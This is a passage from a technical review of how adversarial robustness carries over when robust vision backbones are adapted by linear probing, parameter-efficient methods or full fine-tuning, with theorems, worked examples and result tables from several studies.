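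The theorem also covers other losses, each with its own C and a suitable norm of W. Nern and colleagues checked a regression version on dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes. They trained a small network to predict a shape's orientation, then fitted linear heads to predict its orientation, size and position. At a budget of 16/255, S was 2.29 for an adversarially trained backbone, and the rise in error divided by the head norm was at most 0.10. The corresponding values were 23.80 and 3.32 for an ordinarily trained backbone, and 29.25 and 2.43 for one with random weights. The inequality held by a wide margin in every case.

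### When an attack cannot change a label

A rise in loss does not always change the label. The second theorem deals with the label directly. Suppose the classifier gives image x the label y. No perturbation within the budget can flip it to another class if

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{|f(x)_y-f(x)_j|}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

To prove this, let v be the shift in the features. After the attack, the lead of class y over another class j is

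$$f(x+\delta)_y-f(x+\delta)_j = \big[f(x)_y-f(x)_j\big] + (W_y-W_j)\,v.$$

By Cauchy-Schwarz, the last term is never lower than −‖W_y − W_j‖₂ ‖v‖₂. The lead therefore cannot become negative while ‖v‖₂ is at most the original lead divided by ‖W_y − W_j‖₂. If that holds for every j, class y keeps the highest score. (A shift exactly equal to the limit could produce a tie, and anything smaller rules that out too.)

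For example, suppose class y leads its only serious rival by 2.0, and the two classes' rows of weights differ by a vector of length 1.6. The label is safe for any feature shift smaller than 2.0 / 1.6 = 1.25. If the attacker can shift the features by at most 0.98, the lead stays at or above 2.0 − 1.6 × 0.98 = 0.43. If the attacker can shift them by 2.11, the lead could fall to −1.38, but only if the shift is in the worst direction. The backbone may not allow a shift of that size in that direction, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the label is safe.

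The limit of 1.25 is the distance from the image's features to the nearest decision boundary. It would be exact for an attacker who could move the features anywhere, but real attackers change pixels, and the backbone determines which feature shifts they can produce.

Certificates of this type are older than the theorem. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proved that a perturbation δ cannot change the predicted label if the correct class leads by at least √2 L‖δ‖₂, where L limits how fast the whole network's output can change with its input. Nern and colleagues treated the backbone separately from the head and used PGD to measure how far each image's features move. This suits transfer learning, where the backbone stays the same and the head is new. But PGD can miss the largest shift, so an image that passes the test with a measured shift is not strictly guaranteed to be robust.

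A strict guarantee requires a proven limit on how far the backbone's features can move when the input changes. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) obtains this limit by averaging the features over random noise added to the input. If the averaged features move by at most L for each unit of change in the image, an image whose averaged features are a distance γ from the boundary keeps its predicted class under any perturbation of length below γ/L. With γ = 1.25 and L = 5, this threshold is 0.25.

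Another option is to restrict L during training. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), one network trained this way kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at a budget of 0.20, where every unrestricted network fell to zero. Its head compared the features with stored prototypes of each class instead of using a linear layer. With linear heads, the restriction improved robustness only on MNIST; it did not help on CIFAR-10 and was slightly harmful under stronger attacks on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

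### How loose the bounds are

Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on a wide residual network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. They froze it and trained linear heads on clean images from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). They attacked the resulting models with PGD-20 at 8/255. In the table, the bound is 2 × H × S, and "certified" is the share of images that meet the second theorem's condition with the measured shift.

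| New task | Loss gap | Head norm H | Score S | Bound on loss gap | Certified | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 4.4 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 4.6 | 2.11 | 19.4 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| Intel Image | 0.47 | 3.1 | 1.05 | 6.5 | 26.3% | 56.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the bound is almost twelve times the measured gap. Every certified image survived PGD, but the condition certifies only about a third of the images that survived. The certified shares are also somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives different figures, 11.3% for CIFAR-10 and 4.6% for Fashion-MNIST.

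The bounds are loose because the proofs combine worst cases. Cauchy-Schwarz allows for a feature shift that lines up perfectly with a row of head weights, which is unlikely with hundreds of features. The constant of 2 applies when the network gives the correct class almost no probability, and otherwise the loss changes more slowly. The first theorem also pairs the longest row of W with the largest shift for each image, even if that row belongs to a class the attack hardly affects.

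The encoder of Kowalczuk and colleagues withstood an attack on its features but not PGD on the task loss. This does not contradict either theorem, because both use only the size of the largest shift, and a feature attack is the right way to estimate it.

Small differences in S are not very informative. S is more than twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet the loss gaps are nearly equal and the robust-to-clean ratio is higher on Fashion-MNIST, at 0.67 against 0.60. Very large differences seem more informative. For a second backbone, trained on ImageNet, S rose from 1.27 on ImageNet to 15.7 on CIFAR-10, and most of the robustness disappeared.

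Vulnerability on the original task is another possible predictor. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* tests both attacks on individual images and universal perturbations, where one perturbation has to work on many images. The universal perturbations cut MoCo v3's performance by 36% on ImageNet and by 43% after linear probing. This predictor uses accuracy on the original task, whereas S needs only unlabelled images from the new task.

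Images that pass the second theorem's condition should have some protection against stronger attacks, because they are further from the boundary than they need to be. When Nern and colleagues doubled the attack budget on CIFAR-10, 18.4% of images were still robust, more than the 11.3% certified at the original budget. They took this as a sign that most certified images survive the doubled budget. That is a reasonable guess, but the totals alone do not show how many of the certified images are among the 18.4%.

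Neither theorem can prove that a backbone is fragile, because a large S only weakens the bound, and the classifier may still be robust. Proving fragility takes a bound in the opposite direction. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) derives a minimum error for every classifier built on a set of features from the information those features lose under attack. This bound is also loose. For ordinarily trained networks, it capped robust accuracy at around 30%, while the measured figure was close to zero.

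### Head norm and L2 regularization

The bound on the loss gap is proportional to H, which is a reason to keep the head's weights small. L2 regularization does this by adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Nern and colleagues retrained their heads with a penalty strength of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, H fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the loss gap fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The gap also fell from 0.80 to 0.51 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.47 to 0.38 on Intel Image. S did not change, because the backbone was frozen.

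The CIFAR-10 gap fell by 38% while the bound fell by more than half, so the gap is not simply proportional to the head norm. More importantly, a smaller loss gap does not necessarily mean that attacks change fewer labels. For example, halving every head weight halves every score. The probabilities become less extreme and an attack usually raises the loss by less, but the highest-scoring class stays the same for every image, attacked or not, so robust accuracy does not change.

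This kind of rescaling does not affect the second theorem's condition. In the example above, halving the weights reduces the lead to 1.0 and the difference between the rows to 0.8, so the image still tolerates a shift of 1.25. *CANDOR* (2026), a study of frozen encoders for medical images, also notes that rescaling any head with a Lipschitz constant leaves the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant unchanged. Nern and colleagues reported only losses when comparing regularized and unregularized heads, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rescaling alone.

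Rescaling is a practical concern because ordinary training tends to enlarge the head. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that the head norm increases significantly during linear probing with cross-entropy. Once a head classifies its training examples correctly, larger weights can keep lowering the loss by making the predictions more confident. The larger norm can make predicted probabilities less accurate, which temperature scaling corrects by dividing all the scores by one constant. The same division would reduce the bound on the loss gap, but it would not make any predicted label harder for an attack to change.

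Regularization can protect labels if it changes which features the head relies on. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, works with a simple model in which this is easy to see. There are two classes with opposite means, μ and −μ, the same normally distributed variation around each mean, with covariance Σ, and an attacker with a Euclidean budget. The best linear classifier under attack has the weights

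$$w = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where I is the identity matrix and τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. These are also the weights that minimize a standard objective with an L2 penalty of strength τ. If the features vary independently and feature i has variance λ_i, its weight is μ_i / (λ_i + τ).

Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 10, because the second feature is weak but consistent. With τ = 1, which corresponds to a budget of about 0.51, the best weights are 0.5 and about 0.1. An attacker with this budget can easily reverse the sign of the second feature, so the robust classifier gives it little weight. Training on clean data does not penalize a head for relying on that feature. This could plausibly explain why Jiang and colleagues found that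 an adversarially trained head was 14 points more robust than a clean head on the same frozen features.

### Later theory on frozen representations

Several later results replace the feature shift with a quantity that pretraining can minimize directly. *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that a low adversarial loss on the contrastive task limits the adversarial loss of a simple classifier on the new task. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between adversarial and clean loss by the head's Lipschitz constant times a term that shrinks as the encoder's adversarial contrastive loss falls. This loss rewards a high cosine similarity between clean and attacked features. For features of length 1, the squared distance between two vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so training for high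 similarity also keeps the feature shift small. The result also covers nonlinear heads that have a Lipschitz constant.

Liu and colleagues used the bound to design a robust autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each image before a standard pretrained model receives it. They also constructed an example in which the reconstructions stay close to the original image under attack but the classifier's loss still becomes large, because small pixel errors can cause large shifts in the features of a non-robust backbone.

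A different question is how much data robust transfer needs. In 2024 Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, studied a backbone trained adversarially on t tasks with n examples each, followed by a new head trained on m examples. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the excess adversarial loss on the new task by

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,C_{\text{head}}}{n}+\frac{d\,C_{\text{backbone}}}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,C_{\text{head}}}{m}},$$

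where d is the number of input values, k is the number of features, and the two C terms measure how complex the heads and backbones can be. The cost of learning a complex backbone is spread over all nt source examples. The new task only has to supply enough data for the head, which is useful when k is much smaller than d.

The assumptions are strong. Inputs must come from the same distribution in every task, with only the labels differing, so the result does not cover a move from one kind of image to another. The source tasks must also be diverse enough that a backbone that does well on them under attack will do well on the new task. Watkins and colleagues also train the new head adversarially, so their bound does not isolate inherited robustness. *Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Transfer Learning* (Wang and Arora, 2024) also studies adversarial learning on the new task, starting from pretrained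 models.

A network can build a robust classifier from clean data if pretraining has taught it how. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) is based on this idea. In-context learning means that a transformer labels a new input using labelled examples supplied with it, without any change to its weights. During pretraining, the examples are clean but the new input is adversarially perturbed.

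The paper's simplest case shows why a standard linear classifier isn't robust. One feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and each of the other d − 1 features is weakly correlated with the label, with an average size of λ/2. The standard classifier gives all d features the same weight. With d = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, changing every feature by about 0.051 is enough to cancel the classifier's average margin, whereas a classifier that used only the strong feature would withstand any change below 1. Adversarial training on that one task produces such a classifier, but it fails on tasks where a different feature is strong. A transformer can work out from the examples which feature to use.

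The 2025 analysis covered a single-layer transformer with simplified, linear attention and bounded only its average margin under attack. Kumano's 2026 theorem covers deeper transformers and bounds the error rate. After adversarial pretraining on T tasks, and with N clean examples from a new task, the error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T + 1/N. With standard pretraining, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited data, except in special cases such as when all features have equal variance and vary independently. The theorem assumes that all tasks share one mean and covariance up to a rotation, which makes a new task much more like the old ones than it usually is in practice.

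Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on real images, then tested them on pairs of classes left out of pretraining. On Caltech256, adversarial pretraining gave 74.6% clean and 62.4% robust accuracy, compared with 78.0% and 23.8% for standard pretraining. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 67.0% and 52.8%, compared with 77.4% and 27.6%. If the two classes are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack, so the Caltech256 result is more convincing.

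### Once the backbone changes

Both theorems by Nern and colleagues apply to any classifier of the form f = Wg, even if all its weights have been fine-tuned. But the score S must then be computed on the fine-tuned backbone. A score computed before transfer describes features that the classifier no longer uses, and neither theorem limits how much the score can rise during training. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 backbone raised the score from 0.98 to 8.93. Across their tasks, Nern and colleagues found that the score before transfer did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning.

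The same problem affects adapters, LoRA, visual prompts and any "frozen" backbone whose batch normalization statistics keep updating. In each case, the only way to find out how much robustness is left is to attack the adapted network.

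## Linear probing and full fine-tuning compared on the same backbone

Full fine-tuning on clean data usually destroys far more inherited robustness than linear probing does, at least when the new images resemble the pretraining images. The clearest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which Hua and colleagues adapted copies of the same robust backbone with six methods, always on clean images, and attacked all the resulting classifiers the same way.

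### Six methods on two robust transformers

Hua and colleagues used two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, from ARES 2.0, a public collection of robust models. Both had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with three-step PGD at 4/255. The new tasks were CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, with 57 training images per class for Caltech256. Hua and colleagues attacked the adapted classifiers with PGD-10 at 8/255, twice the perturbation limit used in pretraining.

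The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, both in percent. The methods run from the fewest trained weights to the most.

| Method, trained on clean data | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, Caltech256 | Swin, CIFAR-10 | Swin, Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 89.57 / 19.87 | 82.85 / 32.72 | 90.33 / 21.91 | 85.01 / 47.10 |
| Visual prompt tuning | 97.51 / 10.22 | 85.27 / 8.96 | 98.39 / 14.62 | 86.61 / 11.50 |
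| Biases only | 97.95 / 9.35 | 86.66 / 4.09 | 98.80 / 7.06 | 88.49 / 0.79 |
| LoRA | 97.80 / 21.58 | 84.85 / 6.49 | 98.49 / 13.51 | 87.24 / 1.49 |
| Adapters | 97.65 / 8.15 | 85.59 / 9.65 | 98.68 / 4.26 | 87.35 / 3.90 |
| Full fine-tuning | 97.58 / 9.57 | 80.02 / 6.41 | 98.66 / 0.92 | 87.89 / 0.16 |

Robustness differs most for Swin on Caltech256, where linear probing has 47.10% robust accuracy and full fine-tuning has 0.16%, although their clean accuracies are only 3 points apart. The robust-to-clean ratio is 0.55 for linear probing and 0.002 for full fine-tuning. With ViT on the same dataset, linear probing beats full fine-tuning by 3 points in clean accuracy and 26 points in robust accuracy.

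The choice is harder on CIFAR-10. Linear probing with Swin keeps 21.91% robust accuracy, against 0.92% for full fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy is 8 points lower and its ratio is only 0.24. Hua and colleagues suggest that the frozen features do not suit CIFAR-10 very well. Freezing the backbone lowers clean accuracy much more in other transfers, such as the ones to Aircraft and Cars that Salman and colleagues tested in 2020.

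### Parameter-efficient methods

On Caltech256, the four parameter-efficient methods are much closer in robustness to full fine-tuning than to linear probing. With ViT, the best of them is 23 points less robust than linear probing, and with Swin, 36 points less. All four have higher clean accuracy than linear probing, but by less than 4 points.

LoRA with ViT on CIFAR-10 is the only one of the 16 comparisons in the table in which a parameter-efficient method has higher robust accuracy than linear probing, at 21.58% against 19.87%. Both methods have a robust-to-clean ratio of 0.22, so LoRA's small lead comes from its clean accuracy, which is 8 points higher. LoRA would still be the better choice for this task, since it is more accurate on both clean and adversarial images.

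Training few weights does not by itself protect robustness. ViT-B has roughly 86 million weights. In Hua and colleagues' settings, prompt tuning trains about 92,000 parameters, bias tuning about 100,000, LoRA about 590,000 and adapters about 1.8 million. LoRA trains about six times as many parameters as prompt or bias tuning, yet on CIFAR-10 it keeps more than twice as much robust accuracy. With Swin on Caltech256, training only the biases leaves 0.79% robust accuracy. A bias is a small part of a layer, but changing one shifts the layer's output for every image, and later layers can magnify the shift.

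Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect more damage when more weights change. In their model, an input has d weak features, each normally distributed around η times the label (+1 or −1) with a variance of 1. The pretrained classifier gives each of these features a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They conclude that 99% accuracy requires

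$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}},$$

so a larger k would let the classifier rely on weaker, more fragile features. The derivation has a mistake, because it treats the added weight as if it applied to k new, independent features. When k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which cannot change any prediction, and the requirement remains 2.33/√d. The model therefore gives no support to the idea that damage grows with the number of trained weights.

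Another approach, visual prompting, freezes the whole source model, including its original head, and learns a pattern to add to the input image. A fixed rule then maps some of the old classes to the new ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, tested this with three robust ImageNet models and one standard model on images of flowers, house numbers and textures. The classifiers built on robust models were clearly more robust than those built on the standard model, which had essentially no robustness. However, the test used only FGSM, a weak one-step attack.

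### A CIFAR-100 backbone on three tasks

In 2022 Nern and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a convolutional network. They adapted the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 backbone from their tests of the two theorems to three tasks with clean images, once by linear probing and once by full fine-tuning. They then attacked the resulting models with PGD-20 at 8/255.

| New task | Linear probing, clean / robust | Ratio | Full fine-tuning, clean / robust | Ratio |
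|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 0.60 | 94.2% / 3.9% | 0.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% / 56.2% | 0.67 | 95.1% / 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 0.72 | 90.1% / 7.5% | 0.08 |

Linear probing is more robust than full fine-tuning on all three tasks, but its clean accuracy here is 11 to 23 points lower. On CIFAR-10 it misclassifies 29% of ordinary images, five times as many as full fine-tuning. But with a backbone trained on ImageNet instead, full fine-tuning kept more robustness than linear probing on some of the same tasks.

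Fashion-MNIST is unusual because robust accuracy is still 40% after full fine-tuning. Nern and colleagues did not fine-tune a standard backbone for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 40% is inherited from the pretrained backbone and how much any network would achieve on such simple images.

Their measurements also show how full fine-tuning changes the quantities in the bound on the loss gap. The adversarial sensitivity score S depends on the scale of the features, so the table also gives the product of S and the head norm H, a product that doesn't depend on that scale. Each arrow goes from the linear probing value to the full fine-tuning value.

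| New task | Score S | Head norm H | H × S | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 → 8.93 | 4.4 → 1.3 | 4.3 → 11.7 | 0.74 → 8.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 → 6.68 | 4.6 → 1.3 | 9.7 → 8.4 | 0.80 → 4.49 |
| Intel Image | 1.05 → 6.86 | 3.1 → 1.1 | 3.2 → 7.5 | 0.47 → 5.62 |

S rises by a factor of three to nine, but H falls at the same time, so part of the rise is only a change of scale. On Fashion-MNIST, H × S falls slightly, while the loss gap becomes more than five times as large. The bound of 2 × H × S still holds in every case, but the measured gap grows from between 4% and 9% of the bound with linear probing to between 27% and 37% after full fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that full fine-tuning trains the features and the head together, so the features vary mostly in directions that affect the class scores. An attack that moves the features would then change the scores more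 efficiently. The fine-tuned networks also assign very high probability to their wrong answers under attack, and cross-entropy rises fastest in that range.

### Why 42.2% is so far above 17.70%

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues measured only 17.70% robust accuracy for a linear probe transferred between the same two datasets, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Both studies used wide residual networks, PGD-20 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and their clean accuracies were similar, at 72.05% in the earlier study and 70.9% in the later one.

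The source models are probably part of the explanation. Nern and colleagues downloaded a model with about 46 million weights from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Its developers had trained it with a newer form of adversarial training that combines simple and complex alterations of the training images, with separate batch normalization for each kind. A more robust source model should leave more robustness for the new head to use.

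The attack settings may matter too. Nern and colleagues used PGD steps that change each pixel value by 0.7 of the budget, or 5.6/255. Three steps of that size can cross the whole permitted range, which makes it hard to refine a perturbation. They chose this setting because it gave the highest sensitivity scores, but the best setting for shifting features isn't necessarily the best for flipping labels. The ratio of 0.60 is also suspiciously high, since the network that Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself reached only 0.53. A stronger source model or a weaker attack could explain the difference. Running the same attack on both backbones would show which matters more.

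This uncertainty has little effect on the comparison with full fine-tuning, because both methods started from the same backbone and were tested against the same attack. A stronger attack would have to remove nine-tenths of the linear probe's robust accuracy to bring it down to 3.9%.

### Inherited and newly trained robustness

Hua and colleagues also adapted the robust backbones with adversarial training on the new task, using the same six methods. For each method, they counted the robust accuracy from clean adaptation as inherited and the increase from adversarial training as new. With Swin on Caltech256, adversarial training raised linear probing's robust accuracy from 47.10% to 54.47%, so 13.5% of the final figure was new. The new share was 78% for visual prompt tuning and more than 99% for full fine-tuning. Linear probing had a larger new share on CIFAR-10 than on Caltech256, at 41%.

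This split is a good description of what clean adaptation leaves behind. It is less good at showing how much the robust backbone contributes once adversarial training is added. For that, one has to repeat the adversarial training from a standard backbone, which Hua and colleagues also did. These are the robust accuracies for Swin on Caltech256:

| Method | Robust backbone, clean training | Standard backbone, adversarial training | Robust backbone, adversarial training |
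|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 47.10% | 0.60% | 54.47% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 11.50% | 18.36% | 53.07% |
| Adapters | 3.90% | 10.27% | 52.73% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.16% | 34.77% | 49.13% |

(The table leaves out LoRA and bias tuning, because adversarial training from the standard backbone failed for both, leaving clean accuracy below 2%.)

For full fine-tuning, robust pretraining adds more than 14 points to the final result, although the split attributes only 0.16 points to inheritance. The overlap is larger for visual prompt tuning, where removing adversarial training from the new task eliminates 78% of the final robust accuracy and replacing the robust backbone with a standard one eliminates 65%. Those shares add up to 143%, so it makes little sense to assign each point of robustness to a single source. A method can lose nearly all of a backbone's robustness when trained on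 clean data and still benefit greatly from that backbone during adversarial training.

The same experiments support linear probing on clean data where it suits the task. With Swin on Caltech256, it is only 2 points less robust than adversarial full fine-tuning, and its clean accuracy is nearly 8 points higher. It is also much faster. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* reports times for training a Swin transformer on this dataset for 40 epochs (passes through the training images) on one high-end graphics processor. Linear probing on clean data took 0.71 hours, and adversarial full fine-tuning took 13.50 hours, 19 times as long. Adversarial linear probing took 11.98 hours, so freezing the backbone saves little time if the training is still adversarial.

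Adversarial linear probing had the highest robust accuracy of the six methods on Caltech256 in the 2023 experiments, but its lead was small. The 2025 study adapted a robust Swin from the same collection with one-step FGSM training and found a different order. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 was 56.86% for adapters, 55.50% for biases, 52.21% for linear probing and 50.13% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was the least robust of these four methods in both studies, but linear probing's rank seems to depend on the training procedure.

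Hua and colleagues trained 51 models on five datasets and found that the gap in clean accuracy between linear probing and full fine-tuning predicted well which would be more robust after adversarial training. With Swin on Caltech256, linear probing on clean data was 3% less accurate than full fine-tuning in relative terms, and its adversarial version was 11% more robust. On CIFAR-10, it was 8% less accurate, and its adversarial version was 37% less robust. The correlation across all the models was 0.896. This figure is less precise than it looks because they compared every linear-probing setting with every full fine-tuning setting, so the data points are not independent. On CIFAR-10, for example, 11 settings produced 30 data points.

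### How AutoAttack changes the picture

The clean-data results from 2022 and 2023 all rely on PGD. Hua and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on models they had adapted with adversarial training, but those results suggest how much PGD may overstate a linear probe's robustness. The table shows robust accuracy on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 dog breeds, after adversarial training at 8/255.

| Method, trained adversarially | PGD-10 at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
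|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 45.45% | 30.9% | 73.5% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 43.10% | 34.4% | 67.3% |
| Biases only | 42.75% | 35.9% | 67.3% |
| LoRA | 39.24% | 32.4% | 63.3% |
| Adapters | 42.24% | 36.3% | 68.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 24.79% | 20.1% | 42.5% |

At 4/255, linear probing is the most robust method by 5 points. At 8/255, it is less robust than all four parameter-efficient methods but still much more robust than full fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues think it falls behind because the backbone was pretrained only against 4/255 attacks. Linear probing can't adapt the pretrained features to larger perturbations, while the other methods can.

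This weakness doesn't show up under PGD-10, which ranks linear probing first even at 8/255. Switching to AutoAttack lowers linear probing's robust accuracy by 14.6 points, while the other methods lose between 5 and 9. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10, where adversarial linear probing drops from 37.30% to 26.6% and full fine-tuning from 59.12% to 54.9%.

The 2023 clean-data comparison also used PGD-10 at 8/255, so its figures for linear probing are probably too high. A drop of 15 or even 30 points would not reverse the result for Swin on Caltech256, where linear probing leads full fine-tuning by 47 points. But AutoAttack could plausibly reverse smaller gaps, such as linear probing's 7-point lead over visual prompt tuning with Swin on CIFAR-10.

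The adversarial counterpart of LP-FT starts full fine-tuning from an adversarially probed head. On Stanford Dogs, its AutoAttack accuracies were 30.9% and 73.5%, the same as for adversarial linear probing alone, and the clean accuracies were identical too. Most likely the fine-tuning stage hardly changed the model. Averaged over five datasets, though, starting from this head raised the AutoAttack accuracy of full fine-tuning from 48.3% to 57.0%.

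Two more recent studies contain parts of the missing experiment, but neither compares clean linear probing with clean full fine-tuning on a robust backbone using AutoAttack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used AutoAttack and compared the two methods, but adapted every model adversarially. Robust backbones took the top three places both for linear probing and for full fine-tuning limited to five epochs. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robust backbone ranked ninth, behind backbones with ordinary pretraining. Inherited robustness therefore seems to matter most when adversarial adaptation trains only a linear head or runs for few epochs. Li and colleagues adapted models on clean data with both methods, but used a standard backbone and a 15-step PGD attack.

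### Backbones without adversarial training

Freezing a backbone has no obvious benefit if the backbone has little robustness to preserve. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* tests this with eight ResNet-50 backbones, none of them adversarially trained. Vulnerability here means the percentage of accuracy that attacks remove.

For attacks on individual images, the rank correlation between vulnerability on ImageNet and on the new tasks was 0.79 after linear probing and 0.12 after full fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, it was 0.83 and 0.88. Full fine-tuning seemed to erase the differences between backbones for attacks on individual images but not for universal perturbations. Eight networks are too few to be confident about this, since a correlation of 0.12 among them is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8.

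Fine-tuning also made these networks less vulnerable on average. Attacks on individual images removed 60% of accuracy after linear probing and 49% after full fine-tuning, while universal perturbations removed 49% and 43%. The robust backbones showed the opposite pattern, although the averages include some weak attacks. The gap was larger in a separate test on CIFAR-10, where one-step FGSM removed 53–79% of accuracy from the linear probes and 17–35% from the fine-tuned networks.

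In that test, the most vulnerable probes tended to be those whose class scores changed direction much more under attack than their features did, which suggests that the linear head amplified the perturbation. This relationship was much weaker after fine-tuning. Attacks with many steps might give a different result, according to the study.

Li and colleagues also found no advantage for linear probing with a standard backbone, a ViT-B pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. They adapted it to five datasets with seven methods and measured clean and robust accuracy throughout training, using a very small perturbation budget of 1/255. For each method, they kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures and calculated the area under the curve these formed. Linear probing had a smaller area than full fine-tuning on every dataset, though the difference was sometimes tiny,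 as on Caltech256 (0.24 against 0.26).

A larger area does not mean the finished model is more robust, because the curve can include checkpoints from early in training. On Caltech256, robust accuracy under full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and bias tuning rose to about 25% after 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% by the end. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within the first 1,000 steps.

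## When the new task is far from the pretraining data

Full fine-tuning sometimes keeps more robustness than linear probing. In 2022 Nern and colleagues repeated their comparison with a robust ImageNet backbone instead of the CIFAR-100 one, and full fine-tuning on clean data had the higher robust accuracy on all three tasks. The difference was tiny on Intel Image, whose photographs of landscapes and streets resemble ImageNet's, but large on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose small images look blocky when enlarged to an ImageNet network's input size.

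### The ImageNet backbone on three tasks

The backbone was a WideResNet-50-2, a wider version of ResNet-50 with about 66 million weights, which Salman and colleagues had trained adversarially. Nern and colleagues resized every image to 256×256 pixels, trained for ten epochs and attacked the classifiers with PGD-20 at 1/255. The table also gives the frozen backbone's adversarial sensitivity score S, which measures how far an attacker can move its features. S is 1.27 on ImageNet.

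| New task | Score S | Linear probing, clean / robust | Ratio | Full fine-tuning, clean / robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 0.94 | 93.9% / 85.8% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 0.17 | 98.6% / 38.4% | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% / 0% | 0 | 95.7% / 63.5% | 0.66 |

On Intel Image, the two methods are nearly tied, and full fine-tuning's half-point lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the linear probe classifies 87% of the images correctly, but changing each pixel value by at most one step out of 255 makes it misclassify all of them.

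Regularizing the head does not solve the problem. An L2 penalty on the head's weights reduced the average rise in loss under attack only from 4.14 to 3.57 (14%) on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4 to 7.3 (22%) on Fashion-MNIST. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, the same penalty had cut the CIFAR-10 figure by 38%.

The attack budget of 1/255 is a quarter of the usual 4/255 for images of this size, and Nern and colleagues had used 8/255 with their CIFAR-100 backbone. They reduced it because enlarging a small image turns each original pixel into a block of identical pixels. Since the backbone and the budget changed together, the smaller budget may explain some of the reversal between the two methods.

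It is also unclear how much of the robustness after full fine-tuning is inherited from the backbone. At 1/255, a standard network can have some robustness, as the standard ViT-B of Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues did after full fine-tuning. Fashion-MNIST is easy, so a standard network might achieve much of the 63.5% by itself, but Nern and colleagues did not fine-tune a standard ImageNet backbone for comparison. Their results show that the fully fine-tuned classifiers are more robust, but not that full fine-tuning preserved more of the backbone's robustness.

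Full fine-tuning made the features more stable where they had been least stable. S fell from 53.2 to 9.0 on Fashion-MNIST and from 15.7 to 12.6 on CIFAR-10, but rose from 2.7 to 3.8 on Intel Image. The head norm H fell in all three cases. The product H × S, which does not depend on the scale of the features, fell from 107 to 10 on Fashion-MNIST, from 29 to 14 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.8 to 3.6 on Intel Image. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, full fine-tuning had raised this product on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image. It seems that clean training damages features that are already stable on the new images but can improve unstable ones.

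### Why stability depends on the images

Adversarial training minimizes the loss under attack on the pretraining images. It puts no direct pressure on the network's behavior around images of a different kind. For a small perturbation δ, the shift in the features is approximately

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)\approx J(x)\,\delta,$$

where the matrix J(x) contains the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel value. In a deep network, J depends on x, because different images activate different units. Adversarial training makes J small in the directions that matter around the pretraining images, and J can still be large elsewhere.

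A single feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose that it responds to one input value x as

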